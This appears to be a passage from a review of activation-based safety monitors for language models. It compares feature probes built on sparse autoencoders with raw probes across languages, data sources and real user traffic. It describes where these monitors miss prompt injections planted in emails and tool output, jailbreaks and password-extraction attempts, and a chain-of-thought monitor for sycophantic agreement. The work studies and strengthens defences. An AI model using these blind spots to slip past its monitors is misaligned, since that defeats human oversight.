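Results are similar at a fixed threshold. At 5% false positives, LearnedMask-LoRA detected on average 62% of the unsafe examples across the five larger models, the Gaussian mixture 61% and FreqMask-KM 47%. A feature probe trained on labelled unsafe examples detected 94%. That probe was trained on the same kinds of unsafe data it was tested on, so the comparison measures how much detection drops without labels, not how well the probe would detect a new attack.

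The detectors also depended partly on attack labels, because Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. On Ministral 8B, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25, 100 or 200. A developer with no examples of attacks would have no direct way to tell which setting works well.

The method also probably does not work by recognising harmful concepts. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe examples activated nearly the same kept features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model, but differed in how strongly those features fired. This partly results from the design, since a feature that fires only on dangerous content would rarely be common enough in safe data to be kept in step 3.

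The same paper directly compares raw probes and feature probes trained with labels. The linear feature probe scored as high as the linear raw probe on one model and higher on the other five, by at most 0.023. Its lead was larger at a 5% false positive rate, where it detected 90.5% of unsafe examples on LLaMA3 8B, compared with 74.8% for the raw probe. But without the constant term b in its formula, the feature probe scored below the raw probe on all six models. The paper lists the raw probe only as "linear", which leaves unclear whether it had a constant term, so the constant may account for the difference. A small nonlinear network on raw activations also matched or nearly matched the feature probe's AUROC on every model.

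### New harmless traffic looks unusual too

An anomaly detector can mistake unfamiliar harmless data for an attack. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless data to the test, everyday reasoning questions and conversations with an assistant. At the threshold set for 5% false positives on familiar harmless data, FreqMask-KM flagged between 12% and 92% of the new data, depending on the model. With the new data included, its AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three models because the new harmless data often looked more unusual than the attacks.

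They corrected this with some labelled data. Unsafe examples and new harmless examples tended to fall into different clusters, so adjusting the scores separately in each cluster could lower one group's scores without lowering the other's. Using 1% of the data from each group for this adjustment raised AUROC to at least 0.962 and reduced false positives on the new harmless data to at most 4.1%.

The adjustment used one percent of the roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model, or about 3,100, nearly as many as there were in Smith and colleagues' whole training set. Using about ten examples of each kind still raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892. In both cases, the labelled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the test data, so a third source might well cause the same false alarms.

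### Separating a request from its framing

Methods other than SAEs can also extract something more meaningful than raw activations. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to split an activation into two parts, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. Unlike an SAE, this network learns a single distinction that the researchers chose in advance.

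It learns from pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. For example, two prompts with the same goal might present a request plainly and as part of a film script. Training makes the goal parts similar for prompts that share a goal, and the framing parts similar for prompts that share a framing. Training also discourages overlap between the two parts and requires that, together, they reconstruct the original activation. Farzam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write most of the 6,269 prompts, from which they formed more than 86,000 pairs of each type.

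FrameShield is an anomaly detector that uses only the framing of a prompt. It models the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing is more unusual than that of 95% of them. Smith and colleagues hoped that a probe would detect harmful intent regardless of framing. FrameShield instead detects unusual framing regardless of intent, which should help it with unfamiliar harmful goals. However, it could miss a harmful request in an ordinary framing or flag unusual but innocent role-play.

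The framing and goal parts are only partly separated. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing part, and differences in goal accounted for 18%. The goal part was more distinct, with goal accounting for 37% of its variation and framing for 18%.

Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also works on activations. On their own prompts, the version of FrameShield that reads the final layer was more accurate than JBShield on seven of eight models, with 82% accuracy against 75% on Llama-3-8B. A second version, which uses harmful prompts to select the best layer for each model, was more accurate than JBShield on all eight, with accuracy from 74% to 94%. Both versions depend on a network whose training prompts include attack framings, so FrameShield has had more exposure to attacks than an anomaly detector fitted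 only to safe data.

The results were more mixed on the published jailbreaks from which the researchers had built their dataset. FrameShield's final-layer version had higher accuracy than JBShield on three of four models, including 96% against 77% on Llama-3-8B. But its F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was lower on three models and tied on the fourth. On Mistral-7B, it had 92% accuracy to JBShield's 88%, but an F1 score of 0.64 to JBShield's 0.88. These figures can't be compared with the AUROCs of Chen and colleagues, and the main comparisons include no raw probe, so it is unclear how much of FrameShield's performance comes from separating goal and framing.

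## Do feature probes carry over to other languages and encodings?

Feature probes trained on English can work in other languages, but they reliably outperform raw probes in only one published comparison. We might expect an advantage because a request for help with a nerve agent means the same thing in English, Korean or base64, and SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet contain features that respond to one concept in several languages. A probe that learned such features from English prompts should recognise the same request in Korean. This would help developers, because most labelled safety data is in English but users write in many languages. Goodfire's probes for Rakuten, for example, have to handle Japanese.

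Translating an existing test set keeps the requests and their labels the same, so the cause of a drop in the score is easier to identify than with a new jailbreak.

### The best-known positive result

Bricken and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic prompts about biological weapons, some harmful and some harmless. They then converted a second synthetic set into several languages and encodings. On the converted prompts, the feature probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before conversion, so the conversion lowered the raw probe's AUROC more.

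In a single example prompt, a biology student asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw probe's label changed when the student used text-message shorthand instead of ordinary spelling, but the feature probe correctly labelled both versions harmless.

The result depended on an SAE built for the topic. About 90% of its training data was biology text, which gave it more detailed biology features than a general SAE would have. Adding biology data improved the feature probe on every test set except the one written by people. The feature probe beat the raw probe on the synthetic sets only with max-pooling.

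On the human-written prompts, the raw probe did better than the feature probe. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet with a million-feature SAE, the raw probe did slightly better on that set. The feature probe's advantage on translated prompts therefore comes from data that resemble the training data in everything but language. A developer whose users write their own prompts in any language faces both the shift in language and the shift to human-written text.

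Translation also preserves a dataset's shortcuts. The probe had wrongly learned to treat the academic-formatting feature as a sign of harmlessness. This feature was active on 10% to 15% of the converted prompts, and most of these were harmless. A shortcut can evidently carry over to other languages as well as a concept of harm can, and some of the 0.96 may come from it.

The 0.96 score combines all the languages with base64, so we can't tell whether the features helped with Korean, base64 or both. Base64 is harder in principle, because the model has to decode the text internally before any feature for its meaning can fire. The other studies in this section cover only natural languages, so the only evidence on encodings is this combined score and one prompt in shorthand.

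### A "living room" feature that fails in French

Kantamneni and colleagues compared raw probes with feature probes on eight tasks under distribution shift, using Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained one probe of each kind on the original data and tested both on 300 shifted examples. Raw probes generalised better overall. In three tasks, the shift was a change of language. In three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or replaced the people with cartoon characters. The remaining two used deliberately difficult versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference.

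Each of the three translated tasks is to detect whether a sentence contains a particular phrase: "living room", "social security" or "control group". For "living room", the best single feature was labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms and parlours. It separated the English sentences almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. To find out why, they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

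A feature that never fired would score exactly 0.5, so this one must still have responded to something in the French sentences. For example, if it never fired on sentences without the phrase, it would need to fire on 28% of those with the phrase to score 0.64. It may have responded to other household words, but it was no longer usable as a detector.

The probe's other features could not make up for this. Kantamneni and colleagues examined the eight features with the largest mean differences, and the other seven scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on the French sentences. The best of them was labeled as relating to laboratory materials and equipment, and OpenAI's o1 had ranked that label the least relevant of the eight. Either the label was wrong or the feature was responding to something unusual in the French test set. In both cases, a developer choosing features by their labels would have discarded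 the one that transferred best.

The task makes this kind of failure likely. In English, a feature for the words "living room" works as well as a feature for the idea of a living room, so the training data doesn't favor the idea. No single phrase marks harmful intent, so a probe for it may have to rely more on meaning. The example therefore shows how a feature probe can fail in translation, but it is weak evidence of how often a safety monitor would.

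### From English to other languages in GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran a test closer to real monitoring. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for several kinds of restricted content, including harassment and violence. The researchers ran two tests for each of these two categories. In the first, they trained monitors on English passages and tested them on non-English ones. In the second, they trained monitors on one format, either multi-turn conversations or isolated prompts, and tested them on the other.

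Their SAE had 512,000 features. They trained it on general text and then on chat data but, unlike Bricken and colleagues, added no data about the monitoring task. The feature probe used max-pooling and kept the 1,000 features with the largest mean differences, while the raw probe used the last token.

The feature probe usually beat the raw probe on in-distribution data. Under shift, it generalised worse than a raw probe with an equal in-distribution score in two of the four tests. Its main weakness was poor performance on other languages after training on English. The two methods performed more similarly in the tests involving conversations.

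Comparing probes at equal in-distribution scores doesn't show which one makes better use of a given training set, which is what a developer usually wants to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 training examples bring a feature probe to 0.95 on English and 0.88 on other languages, and a raw probe to 0.90 and 0.86. With 400 examples, the raw probe reaches 0.95 and 0.91. At an English score of 0.95, the raw probe generalises better, by 0.91 to 0.88, but a developer who has only 100 examples would get better results in every language from the feature probe. The finding therefore means that a feature probe's English score overstates how well it performs elsewhere.

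The test set was also small, with 522 passages split across languages, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Prompted probing, which uses no SAE, generalised best. The monitor gives the passage to the language model again, followed by a question such as "Does this passage contain violence?" A raw probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question leads the model to gather what it has computed about violence at that token. Prompted probing matched or beat the ordinary raw probe in all four shifted tests and was the most effective method when labelled examples were scarce.

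The drawback of this approach is the extra compute needed to run the model again. If the question comes after the passage, the monitor can process the passage once and reuse the result for several questions, which reduces the compute needed to check for many kinds of content.

Prompted probing and feature probes both try to direct the monitor towards the right concept, either by naming it in plain words or by searching an SAE dictionary for it. Naming it probably helps across languages because a capable model can apply an English question to a Korean passage, even if no single dictionary feature covers the concept in both languages. Combining the two methods brought no substantial improvement, so SAE features seem to have added little to what the question already elicited.

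### Toxic text in five languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion about features. They trained probes to detect toxic text in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, using two versions of Gemma 2 9B. For each text, they added up each feature's values over all tokens, then set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. Their feature probe used every feature in the dictionary instead of a small selection.

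The researchers concluded that features outperformed raw activations, but their overall averages are nearly tied. They report twelve comparisons, covering two models, three layers, and both original text and text translated into English. By F1 score, the feature probe was ahead in seven comparisons, behind in four and tied in one. The largest difference was 0.014. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of training data, they describe a wider lead for the feature probe, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw-activation probe.

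The raw probe was a weak baseline in both experiments because it used only the last token, while the feature probe used every token in the text. A raw probe that also used every token might have matched or outperformed the feature probe.

The feature probe's drop in performance when it moved from English to another language is more informative. The table gives F1 scores for the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Its last column shows roughly how many of their 20 most important features two probes shared, calculated from the paper's overlap measure.

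| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on English, with text translated into English | Top features shared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 8 of 20 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 7 of 20 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 4 of 20 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 2 of 20 |

The loss ranged from 0.09 for Russian to 0.26 for Chinese. The probe lost less on languages that shared more features with English, which fits the idea that shared features let a probe transfer. Four languages are too few to establish this, though. Similarity between languages also can't be the whole explanation, because the probe lost nearly three times as much on German as on Russian, even though German is much closer to English.

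Translating the texts into English changed no score by more than 0.003, which suggests that much of the loss has little to do with language. If unfamiliar words were the main problem, translation should have raised the scores considerably, although it can also soften insults, which would hide some of the benefit. The toxic texts in each language may have come from different kinds of websites, or annotators may have drawn the line between rude and toxic in different places. To the extent that sources and labelling differ, the experiment measures the effect of those differences as well as the change of language, and even a perfectly language-general feature would not remove the loss they cause.

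### How much do raw probes lose in translation?

Raw probes sometimes lose very little performance in a new language, which leaves little for a feature probe to improve. Wiryadi (2026) took raw probes that detect high-stakes conversations, translated their test sets into Indonesian and ran the probes without retraining. The average AUROC fell from 0.9046 to 0.8957 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.8972 to 0.8873 on Gemma 3 12B. The change of language hurt these probes less than the move from synthetic training data to more natural conversations, which lowered their performance by 6% to 13%.

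This five-week project covered one language and included no feature probe for comparison. An easy test can also hide losses. If the harmless examples are about cooking and the harmful ones about explosives, a probe can separate them in almost any language by recognising the topic. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that when the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, raw probes trained only on English transferred worse to languages with less available text. A small loss in Indonesian therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss in Amharic, especially on borderline requests.

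That study's set-up also helps explain why transfer is unpredictable. The probes were trained on 450 English examples, each with at least 3,584 activation entries, so a vast number of probes fit the English data perfectly. Some of them rely on directions that exist in every language and others on directions specific to English, and a raw probe's inductive bias does not distinguish between the two.

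### What makes a feature language-general?

Several studies have compared the features that matter in different languages, and their results suggest that the layer is one important factor. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduced SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, looked for toxicity features in 13 languages. For each language, it ranked features by how much more often they fired on toxic texts than on clean ones, then used the top few as a detector with no further training. The detector flags a text if any of these features fires anywhere in it. In English, its F1 was above 0.90.

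Languages shared more toxicity features in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. A common explanation is that a model's early layers process particular words and its late layers choose the next word in a particular language, while the middle layers represent meaning more abstractly. Similar languages also shared more features, and the overlap was somewhat greater in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

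The detector built on English features worked well in Russian and French, much worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. A rule of this kind is especially vulnerable to a change of language because it has no weaker signals to fall back on. If its features don't activate on the words of another language, it misses the toxic text altogether. The study did not test a raw probe, so it is unclear whether one would have done better in Arabic or Amharic.

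In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) compared safety features across eight languages in three models. They translated a set of ethically doubtful questions about technology, recorded whether each model's answer was harmful, and found the five features at each layer that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted harmless ones. In the early layers, two languages shared on average less than one of these five features. The overlap rose sharply in the middle layers, where, for example, German and Chinese shared about three of the five features for harmless answers in Gemma 2 9B.

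The models differed in their late layers, where the features were most predictive. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Arabic and Russian still shared more than three of the five features for harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, every pair of languages shared fewer than one on average. English shared the fewest features in the late layers of all three models, with about one or fewer in common with any other language. This is inconvenient for developers, who usually have more labelled data in English than in any other language.

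If an SAE splits one concept into several near-duplicate features, two languages may favour different copies, and these overlaps would then understate how much the languages share. Upadhyaya and Sikdar checked for this by comparing the features' directions. In the late layers of Llama and Gemma, the English features pointed in clearly different directions from those of other languages, so duplicates do not explain why English is isolated there. A bigger limitation for monitoring is that the features predict how a model will answer, not whether a request is harmful. A model may refuse a question in English but answer it in Hindi, so switching languages can also change the label.

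The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement between the studies of feature probes. Bricken and colleagues used a middle layer and found an advantage, while Tillman and Mossing read activations three quarters of the way through GPT-4o and found that feature probes crossed languages poorly. But using a middle layer doesn't guarantee that a feature will carry over, since Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature came from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, well within the range where Upadhyaya and Sikdar saw the most sharing.

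Transfer also depends on how the label is defined. If particular words are enough to predict the label, as in the "living room" task, a feature for those words can beat a feature for the underlying idea. The idea feature may fire on related sentences that don't contain the phrase, so it looks less accurate in English even though it would work in French. Selecting features by mean difference on English data then favours the word feature. A probe with many features is more likely to include some general ones, but its weights still reflect how useful each feature was in English.

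The most direct remedy is to translate some of the training prompts when selecting features and discard any feature that stops activating on the translations. This need not take much data, at least for features that are easy to find. In *Qwen-Scope*, a tenth of the original labelled examples was enough for about 99% of the original performance. However, a developer could also train a raw probe on the translated prompts, which would teach it directly which directions work across languages. A feature probe's advantage is therefore most valuable for languages in which the developer has no examples and no reliable translation, and these are often the languages where English features have transferred worst.

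## Do feature probes carry over to new data sources and real traffic?

The evidence on new data sources is mixed. Raw probes outperformed feature probes on two of the three models in the largest comparison on public datasets, but feature probes lost the least performance in a commercial deployment at Rakuten. Any developer who trains a monitor on public or synthetic data faces this kind of shift.

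### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions planted in emails, code, tables and the output of software tools. The purely harmless datasets contain general instructions and prompts, and emails from the energy company Enron. Two of the password datasets share a system prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 datasets to hold out one at a time.

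Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, which splits the combined data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. A raw probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 this way, but only 0.912 when Fomin scored each dataset with a probe trained without it. The feature probe scored 0.838 in this second test.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the dataset. On Jayavibhav, which is half attacks and half harmless prompts, the raw probe was 94.5% accurate when its training data included other examples from that dataset and 69.1% accurate when it didn't. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Raw probes on three other models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, lost between 0.08 and 0.17 AUROC.

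Even this test is easier than one on a truly new source, because datasets similar to the one left out can remain in training. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin removed them together instead of one at a time, the raw probe's detection rate on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Some harmless prompts also appear word for word in more than one of the harmless datasets, so a probe may have already seen part of a "new" harmless source.

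The AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.838 need careful interpretation because they compare scores from different probes. Of the 17 datasets, 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts and so have no AUROC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes and computed a single AUROC, which compares, for example, an AdvBench prompt scored by a probe trained without AdvBench with an Enron email scored by a probe trained without Enron. Pooling can lower the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own prompts correctly. Suppose one probe gives its harmful prompt 0.3 and its harmless prompt 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.5. The pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the harmful prompt at 0.3 ranks below the harmless one at 0.5.

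A low pooled AUROC can therefore mean that a probe ranks prompts badly within each source, or that its scores drift between sources. Both problems hurt a monitor with one fixed threshold, but a developer can correct drift by setting a separate threshold for each source.

Fomin's confidence intervals are very narrow (0.836 to 0.841 for the feature probe) because they treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. They show that the gap between the two probes is not an accident of which prompts Fomin sampled from these datasets, but they don't show how the probes would compare on a new source. For that comparison, the relevant sample size is the number of sources, which is 17.

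### Planted instructions account for most of the loss

The two probes also used different layers: the raw probe used the final layer, 31, and the feature probe used layer 27, the deepest with a ready-made SAE. To check whether this mattered, Fomin also trained a raw probe on layer 27. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified 82.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the final-layer raw probe and 74.5% for the feature probe. The difference in layers therefore doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. Fomin gives no AUROC for the raw probe on layer 27, so it's unclear whether the difference in layers affects how well the probes rank prompts.

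The table compares the two probes at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B. For each dataset, it gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified correctly when trained without that dataset. This percentage is the detection rate for datasets that contain only attacks, and 100% minus the false-positive rate for harmless datasets.

| Left-out dataset | 8B, raw | 8B, features | 70B, raw | 70B, features |
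|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions planted in emails, code and tables) | 59.9 | 26.1 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| LLMail (instructions planted in emails) | 84.0 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| InjecAgent (instructions planted in tool output) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 28.7 | 100.0 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 73.4 | 65.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 44.8 | 36.2 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 69.1 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
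| Enron (harmless emails) | 84.9 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 92.7 |
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| All 17, weighted by size | 82.3 | 74.5 | 83.0 | 81.2 |

On the smaller model, BIPIA and LLMail accounted for about 7.3 points of the raw probe's 7.8-point lead over the feature probe. Across the other 15 datasets combined, the raw probe led by less than one point. The two probes had similar false-positive rates on the harmless datasets, so the feature probe did worse mainly because it missed more attacks. This looks more like a specific weakness at spotting instructions hidden in emails or documents than a general weakness on new sources.

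Raw probes may share this weakness. When Fomin moved the raw probe from layer 27 to layer 25, its accuracy on BIPIA fell from 59.9% to 14.2%, and its overall accuracy fell to 74.2%, about the same as the feature probe's. In this model, a linear probe seems able to detect a planted instruction easily only in the last few layers. The small loss of information in an SAE could plausibly lower accuracy as much as probing a slightly earlier layer does.

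Both probes read the last token of the user's message, which may have favoured the raw probe. When Fomin instead used the last token of the whole formatted prompt, the feature probe's AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.904, averaged over the datasets that contain both classes, although more of its top features then depended on particular datasets. The same change lowered the layer-27 raw probe's accuracy from 82.3% to 76.5%. These results suggest that the published gap overstates the feature probe's disadvantage, but because they use different measures, they don't show which probe would do better if each read its better token.

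### A reversal on Gemma and a near tie on the largest model

On Gemma-3-27B, the feature probe instead did better than the raw probe, classifying 76.2% of prompts correctly compared with 68.3%. Fomin concludes that the raw probe's advantage is specific to Llama.

However, the Gemma raw probe had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than the 0.912 of the Llama raw probe, which classified 81.8% of prompts correctly. The Gemma probe therefore ranked prompts well, and the threshold of 0.5 was probably in the wrong place. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.920 would allow about 84% accuracy at the best threshold. Real scores may not follow such curves, but the estimate suggests how much a bad threshold can lower accuracy. Fomin reports no AUROC for the feature probe on Gemma, so we can't tell whether it also ranked prompts better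 than the raw probe.

The lead in accuracy still matters in practice, because a developer facing an unfamiliar source doesn't know the best threshold for it and needs a probe that works at the default. But resetting the threshold on a small sample of labelled traffic might remove the advantage, and that doesn't require training an SAE.

On Llama-3.3-70B, with both probes reading layer 50, the raw probe scored 83.0% overall and the feature probe 81.2%. The probes differed much more on individual datasets. The feature probe flagged 7.3% of the harmless Enron emails, compared with 19.5% for the raw probe, but it detected fewer attacks in BIPIA and Mosscap.

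The difference was most striking on InjecAgent, where the feature probe caught every attack and the raw probe caught 28.7%. In all 1,054 InjecAgent prompts, a user makes an ordinary request, the model calls a software tool, and the tool's output contains the attacker's instruction. Because the prompts are so alike, a probe may give them similar scores, so a small change could move most of them across the threshold at once. Raw probes on other models caught anywhere from 0% of the attacks on the smallest Qwen model to 100% on Gemma, and a raw probe on the 70B model's final layer caught 64.8%.

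The feature probe could also have scored 100% by flagging every conversation with a tool call, whether or not it contained an attack, because none of the benchmark's five harmless datasets consists of tool calls. A developer of AI agents would need to know how often the probe flags harmless tool calls, which make up most of an agent's traffic.

### Can a feature for one kind of unanswerable question find the others?

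Fomin's feature probes combine many features, so it is hard to see why any one feature fails on a new source. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked at features one at a time. They studied answerability, which is whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. Like harmful intent, answerability is an abstract property that takes different forms in different settings, though it isn't a safety label.

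They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions that the passage either does or doesn't answer. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of question:

- IDK, whose questions are in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage.
- Equations, in which the final line sometimes uses a variable that has no given value.
- Celebrities, which asks for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with a randomly generated name.

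The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 and public SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. For each SAE, they searched for the individual features that best separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. Their main results use each feature's value before the activation function sets small values to zero. This value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, as in a raw probe, but SAE training has already fixed the weights, so labelled examples are needed only to choose a feature and set its scale and cut-off.

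On new SQuAD questions, the best features at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the raw probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features and the raw probe did well on equations, and a few features matched the raw probe on IDK. On celebrities, some features did well and the raw probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. At layer 20, only one of the selected features beat chance on celebrities, and the raw probe did poorly there too.

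A feature's success on celebrities is of limited use because a developer has to choose a feature before seeing the new data. In the main experiment, the features that did best on SQuAD also transferred better than the others, but further tests didn't show this pattern in general. When the researchers trained on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, both kinds of probe sometimes did considerably worse. They suspect this was partly because BoolQ's unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a similar example, which represents only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

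When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a single feature that was more than 80% accurate on it. A search on SQuAD often would not select these features. For this task, then, the dictionary contained useful features, but they were hard to choose using labels from only one source.

Using more features didn't solve this. The researchers built probes with up to five features by adding promising candidates to the best smaller groups. The larger groups beat the best single feature on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better and sometimes did worse. Five features is few, so this result is weak evidence about probes with hundreds of features, such as Tillman and Mossing's.

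The raw probe was also unreliable across training runs. When Heindrich and colleagues trained it ten times on different random samples of SQuAD, the resulting probes had similar weights, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. A comparison based on one training run could therefore favour either method by luck. Rewording the prompt template, however, made little difference to features or raw probes, so a test that only rewords the instructions would have missed the problem.

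### From synthetic text to Rakuten's customers

The strongest result in favour of feature probes comes from a personal-data filter in commercial use, which the interpretability company Goodfire built for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The filter detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses rather than attacks. Goodfire had no access to the production messages when it built the probes, so they had to carry over from synthetic to real data. Many safety monitors face the same shift.

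The probes label every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. They read layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in pieces of up to 128 tokens. Goodfire trained its own BatchTopK SAE on English and Japanese web text. It has 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the activation vector.

Goodfire compared the probes on three sets of messages in English and Japanese. The first came from the same synthetic source as the training data. The second added synthetic messages designed to resemble production traffic in format and in how often personal data appears. The third contained real messages from Rakuten's users. Goodfire mainly measured recall, the share of names, addresses and other items that the monitor finds, because the priority was to miss as little personal data as possible. It counted an item as an exact match if the probe marked exactly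 the right tokens, and as a partial match if it marked at least half of them.

The feature probe had higher recall than the raw probe, and its recall fell considerably less between synthetic and real messages. It also beat attention-pooled probes, even after Goodfire had tried many settings and several designs for them. Rakuten then deployed the feature probe. A fine-tuned text classifier did as well as the feature probe on exact matches and better on partial ones.

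This result surprised Goodfire because earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. Goodfire cites one of them, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that feature probes generalise less well than probes on raw activations. That study is about deception by the model itself, so it is closer to monitoring for bad behaviour than most of the available comparisons.

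The two Rakuten probes used different classifiers as well as different inputs. Goodfire tried several classifiers and kept the best for each input, which was a random forest for the features and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both combine many decision trees, each of which checks single entries of the input against thresholds, such as whether entry 200 is above 0.3. A random forest averages trees built independently, while XGBoost adds trees one by one to correct the errors of earlier ones. Goodfire also reports a random forest probe on raw activations, so the choice of tree method can't fully explain the difference in results.

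But trees of either kind may suit features better than raw activations. If one feature fires on phone numbers, a tree can identify them with a single test of that feature. In a raw activation, the same information is usually spread across many entries, so a tree needs many tests to approximate the one weighted sum that logistic regression uses. Goodfire tried logistic regression but found that XGBoost worked better on raw activations. If it made that comparison on synthetic messages, though, a different raw probe might have transferred better to real traffic.

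Goodfire built one attention probe on raw activations and another on SAE features, and the random forest on SAE features beat both. Because the second probe also used features, some of the forest's robustness must come from how the forest used them.

When Goodfire compared languages separately, feature probes beat raw probes on Japanese and on mixed data, but not on English alone. It tested both on the training distribution, so we don't know which would do better on real English messages. The Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and an SAE with four times as many features per activation entry, so the difference between languages may partly reflect these changes. In English, feature probes did generally hold up better than raw probes when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled part of the training data.

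Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that SAEs are useful, and outsiders can't repeat the main test because Rakuten's messages are private. Goodfire did publish results that weaken its case, including the English exception and the strength of the fine-tuned text classifier. Its finding is good evidence that a feature probe can be the better choice for a particular system, but weaker evidence that SAE features caused the advantage, because the classifier, languages and task all differ from those in earlier studies.

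### Do thresholds hold on real users' prompts?

Tehabsim and colleagues also saw excess false alarms when they moved raw probes from Dolly to a second collection of real users' prompts, WildChat. The false-positive rate there was between 15% and 26% across the four language models, compared with the intended 5%. It exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model they tested.

The researchers checked several possible explanations. Removing the supposedly harmless prompts that showed explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few disguised attacks among them were not the cause. The number of prompts used to set the threshold was not the cause either. When the researchers set another detector's threshold on a sample of real prompts as small as the Dolly sample, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly.

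Part of the problem is that Dolly also supplied some of the probe's harmless training examples. The probe scored new Dolly prompts lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceeded was too low for real users' prompts. Fomin found the same mistake in cross-validation, where familiar sources make a monitor look better than it is. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts worked better on the other, although not perfectly.

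Detection falls further under a stricter limit on false alarms. When thresholds were set to allow 1% false positives on real traffic, the raw probes detected an average of 19% to 42% of attacks, depending on the model, although their average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.95.

Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test a feature probe, but Fomin's results on harmless datasets give some indication of whether features would help. At a threshold of 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, the feature probe's false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% on Dolly to 14.3% on the Enron emails. The raw probe's rate at the same layer ranged from 0.4% to 15.1% on the same two datasets, so features made the threshold no more stable on this model. Features did better on Llama-3.3-70B, where the highest false-positive rate was 8.0%, compared with 19.5% for the raw probe at the same layer. Dolly had the fewest false alarms on both models,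 which makes it a poor choice for setting a threshold.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested both kinds of probe in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, fixing the thresholds before moving to new data. Their monitors analyse a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. In one task, the monitor must tell whether the model agrees with a user because of its own judgement or because the user stated a preference. For this task, the researchers trained the monitors on moral dilemmas and tested them on questions about whether online comments were sarcastic.

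Each monitor's score is the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passed, so random guessing gives about 0.25. The raw probe scored 0.81 on the moral dilemmas, but both raw and feature probes fell to about chance on the sarcasm task. AUROC fell less, which suggests the fixed thresholds caused much of the failure.

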